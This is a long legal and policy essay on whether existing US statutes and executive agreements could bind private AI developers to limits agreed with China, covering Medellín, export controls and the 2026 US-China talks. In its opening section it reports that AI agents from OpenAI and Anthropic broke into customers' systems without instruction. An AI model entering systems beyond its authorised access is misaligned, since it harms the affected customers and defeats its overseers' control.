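# Enforcing International AI Limits on Private Developers Under Existing Law

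## What would have to be enforced, and what a president can sign

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence is made between governments. In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta train and own the most capable AI models and decide when to sell access to them, and these companies would not be parties to the agreement. A president who promises another country that American AI will stay under some limit therefore has to find a legal power to make the companies comply.

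Congress could supply that power by passing a law. The harder case is a president who acts without a new law and so has only existing powers, meaning authority that Congress has already given the president or an agency by statute. This was the realistic case in the autumn of 2026. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report from September 29, described rising pressure to act after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into customers' systems without being instructed to. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. But bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had stalled, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country did not need a moratorium.

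### The limits, and what a company would have to do

The simplest limit to state is a cap on the size of training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate this total by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the company gets in practice, and the running time in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and pass 10^26 after about 29 days. President Biden used 10^26 as a reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. A cap at that figure would limit a run on those chips to about 29 days. The drafters would also have to decide what counts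 toward the total. A company can train a model in several stages or split the work between data centers, so a cap that counts only the first stage or the largest site is easy to get around.

A delay before release is a milder kind of order to stop. The company may finish its model but must hold it back for a fixed time, and it would usually have to disclose something too, since the delay is meant to let someone test the model. The difficulty is defining "release". An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to submit certain advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", which can happen well before public sale. Even a rule that counted sharing with partners as release would let the company use the finished model internally during the wait, for example to write code for the next one.

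Another limit would bar the transfer of model weights or chips. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. They are computer files, so once a single copy has been sent abroad, the model cannot be recalled. A serious bar would therefore require the company to protect the files from theft as well as keep from sending them abroad. Chips are easier to count, but a ban on shipments alone would not stop foreign customers from renting computing time on chips in data centers.

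A duty to report incidents requires only disclosure. The company tells its own government that a model has done something dangerous, and that government decides what to pass on. The break-ins of 2026 show why such a duty matters to an agreement between states. The companies knew about the break-ins first, and a government cannot warn another government about events it does not know about.

Inspection is the most intrusive of the five, because the company must admit outsiders to its laboratories and data centers and show them its records. It would also make the other limits believable, because without it the only evidence that a training run stopped at the cap is the company's own statement. A company with valuable secrets might tolerate inspectors from the American government but fight hard against Chinese ones.

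The five limits therefore place three kinds of demands on a company: to stop an activity, to disclose information, or to admit inspectors. The distinction matters because American statutes often authorize one of these demands without the others. For example, a law that lets an official forbid a sale may give that official no right to enter a building.

### What a president can sign

The Constitution describes one way to make a treaty, but several quicker instruments have developed in practice. A president who wants an AI agreement can choose among five.

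| Instrument | Who has to agree | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president, plus two-thirds of the senators present | The Senate took more than eight months to approve New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia that President Obama signed in April 2010. |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president, plus a majority in each house | Congress took about four months to approve the interim agreement on nuclear missiles that President Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in May 1972. |
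| Agreement resting on existing statutes | The president, using powers Congress has already granted | President Carter issued orders to carry out the Algiers Accords, which freed the American hostages in Iran, on the day the two countries accepted them in January 1981. |
| Agreement resting on the president's own powers | The president, using powers that come from the Constitution | President Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union by an exchange of letters in November 1933, after less than two weeks of talks in Washington. |
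| Political commitment | The president, who takes on no obligation in international law | Two leaders can make one at a single meeting. |

The three in the middle are executive agreements, which the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Other countries have little reason to care about the label, since treaties and executive agreements bind the United States equally under international law. A political commitment is not binding under international law, so if one side breaks it, the other can protest, retaliate or withdraw, but has no legal claim.

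The label matters more in domestic law. Congress can pass a law to carry out a treaty, or write the necessary powers into the act that approves an agreement. An agreement that rests on existing statutes reaches only as far as those statutes do. The president's own constitutional powers are broad over diplomacy and the armed forces but limited over what a company computes on its own premises. A binding agreement of any of these kinds may still give American courts no rule to apply against a company, as the Supreme Court's ruling in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) made clear for some treaties.

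A president could make a nonbinding political commitment to Beijing and enforce it in the United States under an existing statute. The order to the company would take its force from the statute, so it would be about as strong as if the commitment were binding. For controlling private developers, the choice of statute therefore probably matters more than the choice of international instrument.

The subject of the agreement can still narrow the options. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, allows the government to commit to limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only by treaty or with further legislation. A binding promise about AI in weapons could fall under that rule. A cap on training commercial models is less clearly covered, although lawyers could argue about a model that the armed forces also use.

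### Statute, regulation and executive order

Three kinds of written rule matter to a company in the United States. The first is a statute, a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. A statute binds private companies directly, can punish violations with fines or prison, and stays in force until it expires, Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

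An agency writes a regulation using power granted by a statute. A valid regulation binds a company just as a statute does, but unlike a statute, it can be challenged on the grounds that the agency exceeded its statutory power or skipped a required procedure. Ordinarily the agency must publish a draft and consider public comments, which takes months or longer. Federal law exempts rules involving military or foreign affairs from this requirement, and an agency carrying out an international agreement would very likely try to use that exemption.

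An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials must follow it, but a private company must do so only if the order uses a power over that company that a statute or the Constitution gives the president. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such power. The June 2026 order on AI avoids this problem by making its review voluntary. A president who wanted to make the review mandatory would have to point to a statute, and the next president could cancel the order by signing another.

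### The talks between the United States and China, September to November 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up as part of a wider bargain over trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first official AI dialogue was part of a round of trade consultations in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

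That visit produced two promises about AI. As Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), a White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet next by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI of every kind. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same two items in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but called the technology AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese statement as one page long and light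 on details, and the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

Trump opposed going further on September 26, the day both governments' statements appeared. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and added, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." KSL reported that three days later Trump said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. Trump has also pointed to the Justice Department as an existing guardrail. The domestic alternative on offer was a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, which The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2.

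None of this quite contradicts the September promises, since a government can run a hotline without slowing anything down. Expectations for November were a little higher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each company would still be free to ignore those practices.

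The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Bessent revealed the one concrete result on AI in a television interview the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He gave two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second promise is much narrower and would not cover smaller strikes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)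 notes that by November 28 neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Other, less authoritative accounts of Shenzhen go further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of joint safety rules, a change of tone from September. The only agreed guardrail in Bessent's account is the military one. Neither government appears to have published any testing standard, definition of an incident or limit on development from the dialogue planned for November.

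None of these arrangements limits a private developer. The incident channel connects two governments, the dialogue is a series of meetings, and the Shenzhen understanding concerns military use of AI. On November 20, 2026, an American company could have trained and released a model of any size without violating anything Trump and Xi had agreed to.

On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. The United States could do this without an agreement with China.

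### Four tests for a power

Whether an existing power could be used to enforce an AI agreement depends on four things. First, the power has to cover the conduct the agreement limits. Export controls, for example, could clearly be used against sending model weights to another country, but it is doubtful that they could be used against a training run conducted entirely in Texas.

Someone also has to be able to check compliance. Limits on public releases are easier to check than limits on training runs, because everyone can see a release, while a training run can look from outside like any other use of a data center.

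The penalty has to be severe to deter companies this large. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in September 2026, according to KSL. A fine of $1 million would be one two-millionth of that, and a company that expected a forbidden training run to put it ahead of its rivals might treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Prison terms for executives, or the loss of a license the company needs to operate, are harder to treat as a business expense.

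Last, the order has to stay in force for as long as the agreement does. A court can suspend it, and either the president who issued it or a later one can withdraw it. The difference between Trump's remarks in September and those reported in November suggests how quickly a president's position can change.

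## Why an agreement does not by itself bind a company

A president acting alone can rarely make a promise to another country legally binding on American companies. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which involved a murder conviction and the right of arrested foreigners to contact their consulates.

### What happened in *Medellín*

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a treaty the United States ratified in 1969, gave him the right to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest, but the police did not tell him so. Medellín first complained about this after a jury had convicted him and his appeal had failed, and the Texas courts ruled that this was too late.

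Mexico meanwhile sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, or World Court, on behalf of Medellín and other Mexicans in American prisons. In its 2004 *Avena* judgment, the World Court found that the United States had violated the Convention in 51 cases. The United States had to provide "review and reconsideration" of those convictions and sentences, even where a state's rules treated the complaint as too late, but could choose how. In February 2005 President George W. Bush wrote in a memorandum to his attorney general that the United States would meet this obligation by having state courts give effect to the judgment. A week later his administration gave notice that it was withdrawing from the protocol under which Mexico had sued.

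Medellín took the judgment and the memorandum back to the Texas courts, which rejected his claim. The Supreme Court upheld their decision by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law. He had to decide whether it also bound a court in Texas. American judges treat some treaties as self-executing, which means they become federal law as soon as the United States ratifies them. Other treaties are non-self-executing, and courts will not enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention but had passed none for World Court judgments.

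The duty to obey those judgments comes from Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with them. Roberts read these words as a promise that governments would act later through their political branches, unlike "shall" or "must", which sound more like instructions to a judge. He also relied on the Charter's remedy for disobedience, which allows the winning side to go to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He reasoned that if the judgments were automatically binding in American courts, Mexico would not need the Security Council and the veto would be pointless.

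The memorandum did not help Medellín either. The government argued that a treaty that obliges the United States to do something implicitly authorizes the president to carry out that obligation. Roberts replied that the president has many diplomatic and political tools for this, but that turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law is a job for Congress. The Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not operate as law by themselves, so a president who gave them that effect would be legislating alone.

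Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The United States was still bound by *Avena* under international law, and nobody could enforce it against Texas.

An AI agreement that a president signed alone would start from a weaker position than the UN Charter, which the Senate approved. Suppose Washington and Beijing each "undertake to prevent" training runs above 10^26 operations, and an American company starts a larger one the next day. The Justice Department could not prosecute or sue the company under the agreement, because it contains no rule that a court could apply to the company. A rival company or a campaign group could not sue under it either. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that judges presume even a self-executing agreement gives private parties no right to sue.

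### The dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority was looking for words that treaty drafters have no reason to write. Britain virtually always requires an act of Parliament before a treaty changes domestic law, while many treaties take effect directly in the Netherlands. Negotiators from dozens of countries are unlikely to write a single clause that settles how the treaty will take effect in each legal system, so Breyer argued that a treaty's silence on this "proves nothing at all".

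The Constitution makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Court had treated a treaty provision as self-executing. He found only two that held otherwise, and the Court had effectively reversed itself on one of them four years later. He added that the equally authoritative Spanish text of the Charter uses the phrase "compromete a cumplir", a plain obligation to perform.

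Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority in Medellín v. Texas, but he agreed with much of Justice Breyer's dissent and called the case closer than Chief Justice Roberts had allowed. Breyer gave seven reasons for enforcing this particular judgment. Roberts's best reply was that, under such a method, senators voting on a treaty could not know whether they were making domestic law.

Even Breyer's approach would probably not bind an AI company. He would have asked whether a provision gives people specific legal rights, whether it sets a standard that judges can readily apply, and whether its subject is ordinary work for courts, such as property or contracts. A numerical cap on training sets a definite standard, but it gives no individual a right. A mutual restraint between rival powers also looks more like a promise not to engage in hostilities, which Breyer gave as an example of a matter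 for the political branches. Courts would also have to invent a penalty. Breyer's dissent matters more for clauses such as one protecting a company's trade secrets during an inspection. That would be a specific private right of the kind judges routinely enforce, though the clause would still need to be in a treaty.

### How much power the president has without a statute

Roberts tested Bush's memorandum against a scheme from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion there, and judges have used it ever since. Jackson thought that a president's power depends largely on what Congress has done:

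- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is "at its maximum", because it combines the president's own authority with whatever Congress can give.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" and must rely on independent powers. Long silence from Congress can then count in the president's favor.
- If the action goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". The action survives only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot take away.

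The government argued that the treaties authorized Bush's memorandum. Roberts instead placed it where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", because he read the Senate's understanding that the treaties would have no domestic force as an implied ban on a president giving them that force. Under this rule, signing a non-self-executing treaty can leave a president worse off in court than if the Senate had never considered the subject. Breyer would have placed the memorandum in the "zone of twilight" and left open how far the president's power went.

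If a statute covered an AI company's conduct, an order to the company would have Congress's authority behind it, and the remaining dispute would be about what the statute means. Without such a statute, the company would point to the AI bills that Congress has considered and not passed, and argue that the president is acting against Congress's will, where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". A similar argument succeeded against Truman, because Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures when it wrote the labor law of 1947. A stalled bill is weaker evidence of opposition than a rejected proposal, and the Court has said that silence from Congress does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy. The order would therefore more likely fall in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president would still need some independent power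 to restrict what a company does with its own computers, and would have no history of similar orders to cite.

### Agreements that did change private rights

Presidents have sometimes changed people's legal rights through executive agreements, and a government lawyer defending an AI order would certainly cite the cases.

The first two cases arose from President Roosevelt's recognition of the Soviet Union in 1933. As part of that deal, the Soviet government transferred to the United States its claims to money in America, including the assets of Russian companies it had nationalized. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the money was a Russian metal company's deposit with a private banker in New York. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), a state official held the remaining assets of a Russian insurer's New York branch, and foreign creditors wanted them. The federal government won both times,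 although New York's law and policy favored the other side. The Court treated the settlement of claims as part of the president's power to recognize foreign governments.

The most useful case for a president is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which concerned the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, had sued Iran for $3,436,694.30 that it said it was owed for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. A court had attached the property of some Iranian banks, meaning that it set the property aside to pay any judgment. Under the hostage deal, the United States had to cancel all such attachments, send the assets back and end the lawsuits. The claims would go to a new international tribunal.

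Justice William Rehnquist considered these steps separately. He found authority to cancel the attachments and move the assets in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block or regulate transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency. The statute includes the words "nullify" and "compel," so this part of the order ranked strongest in Jackson's scheme.

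Suspending the lawsuits was harder to justify, because neither IEEPA nor an 1868 law about Americans imprisoned abroad authorized it. Rehnquist upheld it anyway because Congress had long accepted the practice. Presidents had made at least ten binding settlements of this kind since 1952, including one with China for $80 million. Congress had passed a law in 1949 to distribute the proceeds of such settlements, and had amended it repeatedly as new settlements were made. It had also held hearings on the Iran deal without objecting. Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow and that he was not giving presidents a general power to settle claims.

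*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) extended the idea to state law. California required insurers doing business there to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find unpaid ones. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German fund would handle such claims, and the federal government wanted insurers to disclose policies voluntarily. The agreement did not expressly override state law, but the Court struck down California's law, five to four, because it conflicted with the president's policy.

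The government relied on all four cases in *Medellín*. Roberts answered that they concerned "a narrow set of circumstances" in which executive agreements settled civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. Presidents had been making such agreements for 200 years, and Congress had accepted them. Nobody could find an earlier example of a president ordering state courts to reopen criminal cases.

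After the Supreme Court's decision, it is doubtful that signing an agreement with Mexico, instead of writing a memorandum, would have been enough for Bush. Quigley's *President Bush's Directive on Foreigners Under Arrest* describes an opinion in the Texas court that distinguished the two because Congress had accepted the settling of disputes by executive agreement, but not by a memorandum to the attorney general. Roberts, however, relied on the subject of the earlier agreements as well as their form.

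### Is an AI limit like a claims settlement?

A deal with China to avoid a dangerous race would somewhat resemble the hostage deal. It would be at least as important to foreign policy, and Rehnquist thought it mattered that the hostage settlement was a necessary part of resolving a major dispute. A federal limit on companies would also leave state criminal judgments alone, unlike Bush's memorandum, which Roberts said reached "deep into the heart of the State's police powers". Roberts limited his ruling to the facts before him, so a president could argue that it does not cover a different kind of order.

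Claims settlement differs from limits on AI training more than it resembles them. It deals with debts between Americans and foreigners. Such debts are already a matter between countries, and a claimant often has little hope of payment unless the government negotiates. A training run that a company conducts in Texas on its own chips involves no such debt.

People who lost rights in the settlement cases also tended to get something in return. Dames & Moore could take its claim to the tribunal, and if the tribunal had no jurisdiction over it, the firm could return to the American courts. The president's policy in *Garamendi* benefited the insurers by freeing them from California's demands. A company under a training cap would have to stop training at the cap and would get nothing in return.

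Most importantly, Congress has never approved anything like an executive agreement that caps AI training. It supported claims settlements with a statute, a procedure and decades of amendments, but there is no line of executive agreements limiting private AI research that it has known about and left alone. The settlement cases therefore give a president little help in imposing a training cap. They would be more useful for overriding a state law that conflicted with the agreement, such as one requiring companies to publish security details that the two governments had agreed to keep secret. Even then, the state would have a good argument under *Medellín* that *Garamendi* applies only to claims settlements.

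### Agreements that rest on existing statutes

Roberts wrote that a president may still comply with a non-self-executing treaty "by some other means", so long as they are constitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court gave an example in a footnote. After the World Court drew a sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine in 1984, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, issued a rule that followed the new line. People at sea had to obey the agency's rule, and nobody needed to decide whether the judgment itself was American law.

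A president can plan for this by promising only what existing statutes allow the government to do. The Obama administration took this approach in November 2013 when it joined the Minamata Convention on Mercury, which limits mercury mining, trade, use and emissions. The State Department said the United States could meet its obligations under existing legislative and regulatory authority, and the administration accepted the convention without submitting it to the Senate or asking Congress for a new law. American companies already had to follow federal mercury rules under statutes such as the Clean Air Act, and agencies continued to enforce those rules.

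The Paris Agreement on climate change was a bigger test. Obama accepted it in September 2016 without seeking the Senate's approval. Some of its duties were binding, such as submitting a national plan and reporting on progress, but each country set its own emissions target and was not legally bound to meet it. The Americans held up the final session in Paris until "shall" became "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, because a binding target would have made it much harder to bypass the Senate.

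The agreement did not protect the rule that was supposed to deliver much of the American reduction, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut power plant emissions under the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016 and ruled in 2022 that the EPA had exceeded its powers. An AI agreement would carry the same risk. If a court decides that the statute used to enforce it does not cover training runs, the president's promise to China would not give the government the power to regulate them.

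Scholars disagree about whether presidents should make binding agreements on this basis. Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro defend the practice in *Executive Agreements+* (2016), arguing that if Congress has already adopted a policy at home, an agreement can persuade other countries to adopt it without changing what any American must do. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argued in *Triptych's End* (2017) that the usual sorting of agreements into treaties, congressional agreements and purely presidential ones is too rigid. He would look at how far Congress has approved the policy and how much new obligation the agreement adds.

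Critics think this lets presidents infer too much. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith (2018), in *Presidential Control over International Law*, warn that presidents now make and end international commitments with little check from Congress. The inference from domestic statutes is a particular concern because a Congress that lets an agency regulate mercury has not necessarily agreed to promise foreign governments that the regulation will continue. Once the president has made that promise, Congress cannot repeal its own law without putting the United States in breach.

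The critics' case is stronger for AI than it was for mercury. Congress had legislated specifically about mercury, but a president limiting training runs would have to rely on statutes about exports, emergencies or defense production. Congress wrote those statutes for other purposes, so it is hard to argue that it has already adopted a policy of limiting AI training.

However, this debate is about whether the president may make the promise. A company fighting an order would mostly argue about whether the statute supports the order, and a court could uphold the order without ruling on the agreement. The agency would still need a reason that the statute recognizes. When the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases partly because doing so might weaken the president's position in climate talks, the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Clean Air Act did not allow that reason.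 An agency that cited a promise to China could lose on the same ground unless it also explained how the limit served the statute's purpose, such as national security.

### Limits on armaments

Section 2573(b) of Title 22, a 1961 rule, requires a treaty or a new law for militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons, so it blocks some AI agreements that have neither. It covers commitments made under "any other Act" as well as under the arms control law itself.

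Even if an existing export or emergency law allowed a president to bind the companies, it would not authorize the president to make a binding promise about weapons. Congress would have to vote again, as it did in 1972 for President Nixon's interim agreement on nuclear missiles.

A commercial AI model does not seem to be an armament of the United States in the ordinary sense of the words, since a private company owns it and sells it mainly to civilians. The history printed with the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section also supports the president's position. Before 1994 the ban covered any obligation to limit the armed forces or armaments, but Congress then narrowed it to militarily significant limits. A temporary cap on commercial training would probably fall outside the narrower ban.

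An agreement would be more vulnerable to challenge if the armed forces depend on the models it limits. Opponents could argue that a cap on the largest training runs would deny the military its next generation of targeting or cyber tools, and the president might have strengthened that argument by telling the public that AI will decide future wars. An agreement that named military systems, or limited models built under a defense contract, would be much more vulnerable.

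A political commitment avoids the section because it does not "obligate" the United States. When Nixon's interim agreement was about to expire in 1977, the Carter administration and the Soviet government issued parallel statements that they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a new treaty. Neither side took on a legal duty, and the administration did not need another vote. A president could make the same kind of commitment to an AI cap.

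### Telling Congress

A president can make some executive agreements without Congress's approval, but the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements other than treaties. Amendments that took effect in 2023 made the reports monthly and extended them to nonbinding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. A written political commitment with China to limit AI would almost certainly qualify. An exception for nonbinding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies might cover some understandings about military AI.

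This law does not give Congress a vote, but it affects enforcement by requiring the State Department to explain the legal authority for each agreement and to publish most texts within 120 days of their taking effect. A company's lawyers would study any explanation they could obtain. If the State Department named one statute and the Commerce Department later relied on a different one, the company would ask why. The agencies therefore need to settle on their legal theory before the president signs.

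### Decisions the parties make later

An AI agreement would need regular changes. Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a cap of 10^26 operations could soon be too loose. The parties could set up a committee with the power to lower the cap, but the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) shows that the committee's decisions would have very little effect in an American court.

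The case came from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rich countries had to stop producing one of these chemicals, the pesticide methyl bromide, by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were "critical". At a meeting in 2004, the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for critical uses in 2005. The United States could produce or import 7,659 tons of this, and the rest was to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that countries should take their stocks into account and minimize use where feasible.

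The EPA then issued a rule allowing the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the agency had not reduced the figure to reflect American stocks, which seemed to be at least as large as the allowance. The group had a better argument than Medellín. The Senate had approved the Protocol, and Congress had told the EPA to grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

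It lost anyway, because Judge A. Raymond Randolph held that the parties' later decisions were political commitments, which governments could enforce through negotiation but courts could not. The Protocol had left the details of the exemption to future meetings, and Randolph called this an "agreement to agree". If the members of a fuel-saving treaty later settled on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he reasoned, nobody would think that American drivers had a new law to obey. He added that if the decisions were law, Congress might have handed its lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

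The D.C. Circuit left open whether other kinds of decisions made under a treaty could have legal force. Congress had defined the Protocol to include "adjustments", a formal kind of change, but both sides agreed that these decisions were not adjustments. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, emphasized that the decisions filled a gap in the text rather than interpreting an unclear term. A committee ruling on whether fine-tuning counts toward a training cap might therefore carry more weight than one that lowers the cap.

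If a committee in Geneva voted to cut the cap from 10^26 to 10^25, an AI company's legal obligations would therefore not change until an American agency issued a new order. The agency could act quickly if its statute allowed it to, and Randolph said expressly that presidents may still make agreements within the limits of existing law. But if a later administration disliked the new cap and kept the old one, no court would order it to adopt the new one because of the committee's vote.

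### A drafting checklist

Drafters of an executive agreement aim to make a later order under a statute easier to defend. Wording that tries to bind American courts directly belongs in a treaty that the Senate will vote on. Stevens cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as an example, because it makes certain seabed rulings enforceable "in the same manner as judgments or orders of the highest court". A president who signed such a clause alone would need help from Congress or the Senate to keep the promise.

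| Part of the agreement | Wording that helps | Wording that hurts |
|---|---|---|
| How each country carries it out | "Each party shall apply this limit through its existing laws and regulations." | "Each party undertakes to adopt legislation." A company could quote this as an admission that existing law is not enough. |
| What it limits | A named activity that fits the statute the agency will use, with a number and a rule for what counts toward it. | "The development of superintelligence", with no definition. An agency could not tell a company when to stop. |
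| Why the limit exists | A specific finding about national security, if the statute requires one. | A general wish for fair competition or good relations, which the statute may not accept as a reason. |
| Later changes | "A change applies in each country once that country has adopted it under its own law." | "Decisions of the committee are binding on developers." |
| The armed forces | An express statement that the agreement does not limit armed forces or their armaments. | "All AI systems, civilian and military", which invites a challenge under section 2573(b). |
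| Disputes | Talks between the governments, with a right to suspend the limit if the other side cheats. | A promise to comply with a tribunal's rulings, which could leave the president with an order that no American court will enforce. |
| Starting date | The day both governments confirm that their orders to companies are in force. | The day of signature, when the United States could be in breach before any agency has acted. |

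## Using export controls to stop a model's release or transfer

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the executive branch decide which goods, software and technology may leave the United States. Of the existing powers, it is the best suited to banning the transfer of model weights abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and relied on ECRA to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models, and the company shut both down worldwide for more than two weeks.

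### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Almost everything in the United States is subject to these regulations, but most goods can go to most countries without a license. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number. A company that wants to export a listed item looks up the number, checks the destination, and applies for a license if the regulations require one. BIS can approve the application, refuse it, or attach conditions. An unlisted item can still need a license if, for example, it is going to a weapons program or a foreign military intelligence agency.

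A company can also make an export without sending anything abroad. If it reveals controlled technology to a foreign person who is in Texas, for example, the regulations count this as a "deemed export" to his or her home country. U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose, but an engineer on a work visa usually is.

| What a company does | How the EAR treat it |
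|---|---|
| Sends a file of model weights from Texas to a server in Singapore | An export |
| Sends the file on from Singapore to Malaysia | A reexport |
| Hands the file to another firm inside Singapore | An "in-country transfer", which means a transfer inside a foreign country |
| Gives the file to a French engineer in San Francisco who is on a work visa | A deemed export to France, if the weights are controlled technology |
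| Lets a customer in Paris put questions to a model that stays on a server in Texas | Disputed since June 2026 |
| Trains a model in Texas with only American staff | No export |

Changing the public list takes time, so BIS also uses "is informed" letters. With these, it can require one company to get a license for a named item or transaction without public rulemaking. BIS sent them to the chipmaker NVIDIA as recently as 2025 about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The letters usually concern particular customers suspected of links to weapons programs, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often come before a broader public rule.

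ECRA also lets the government restrict what "US persons" do for foreigners, even when no American item is transferred. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. In October 2022 BIS required US persons to get a license before supporting advanced chip production at certain factories in China, and equipment suppliers pulled American staff out of Chinese plants within days. But Congress limited this power to a short list of subjects, which includes nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services, but not AI development.

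### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States already uses these regulations to enforce the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control regime that is not legally binding. The regime dates from 1996, and its 42 member states agree by consensus on a list of weapons and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Each government then decides for itself which exports to license.

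When Wassenaar members change the control list, BIS issues a rule adding the changes to the Commerce Control List. An American company that then ships a newly listed item without a license violates the EAR, and a court can punish it without considering what Wassenaar requires. An AI agreement that barred the transfer of certain model weights could work the same way.

The arrangement also shows how slowly a government may keep a nonbinding promise. In December 2013 the members agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to extract data or take control. BIS proposed a rule in 2015. Security researchers and companies objected that it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws with colleagues abroad, so the American government negotiated changes with the other members. BIS issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight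 years after the promise, and American companies had no new duty until then.

ECRA suits this kind of enforcement better than most statutes because its stated purposes include furthering foreign policy and meeting the country's declared international obligations. An agency that restricted exports to keep a promise to China would therefore have a reason the statute recognizes, which the Environmental Protection Agency lacked in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Teter's *Out of Control* points out that, under the statute, controls the United States applies alone should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. A control that other countries adopt at the same time fits that policy more easily.

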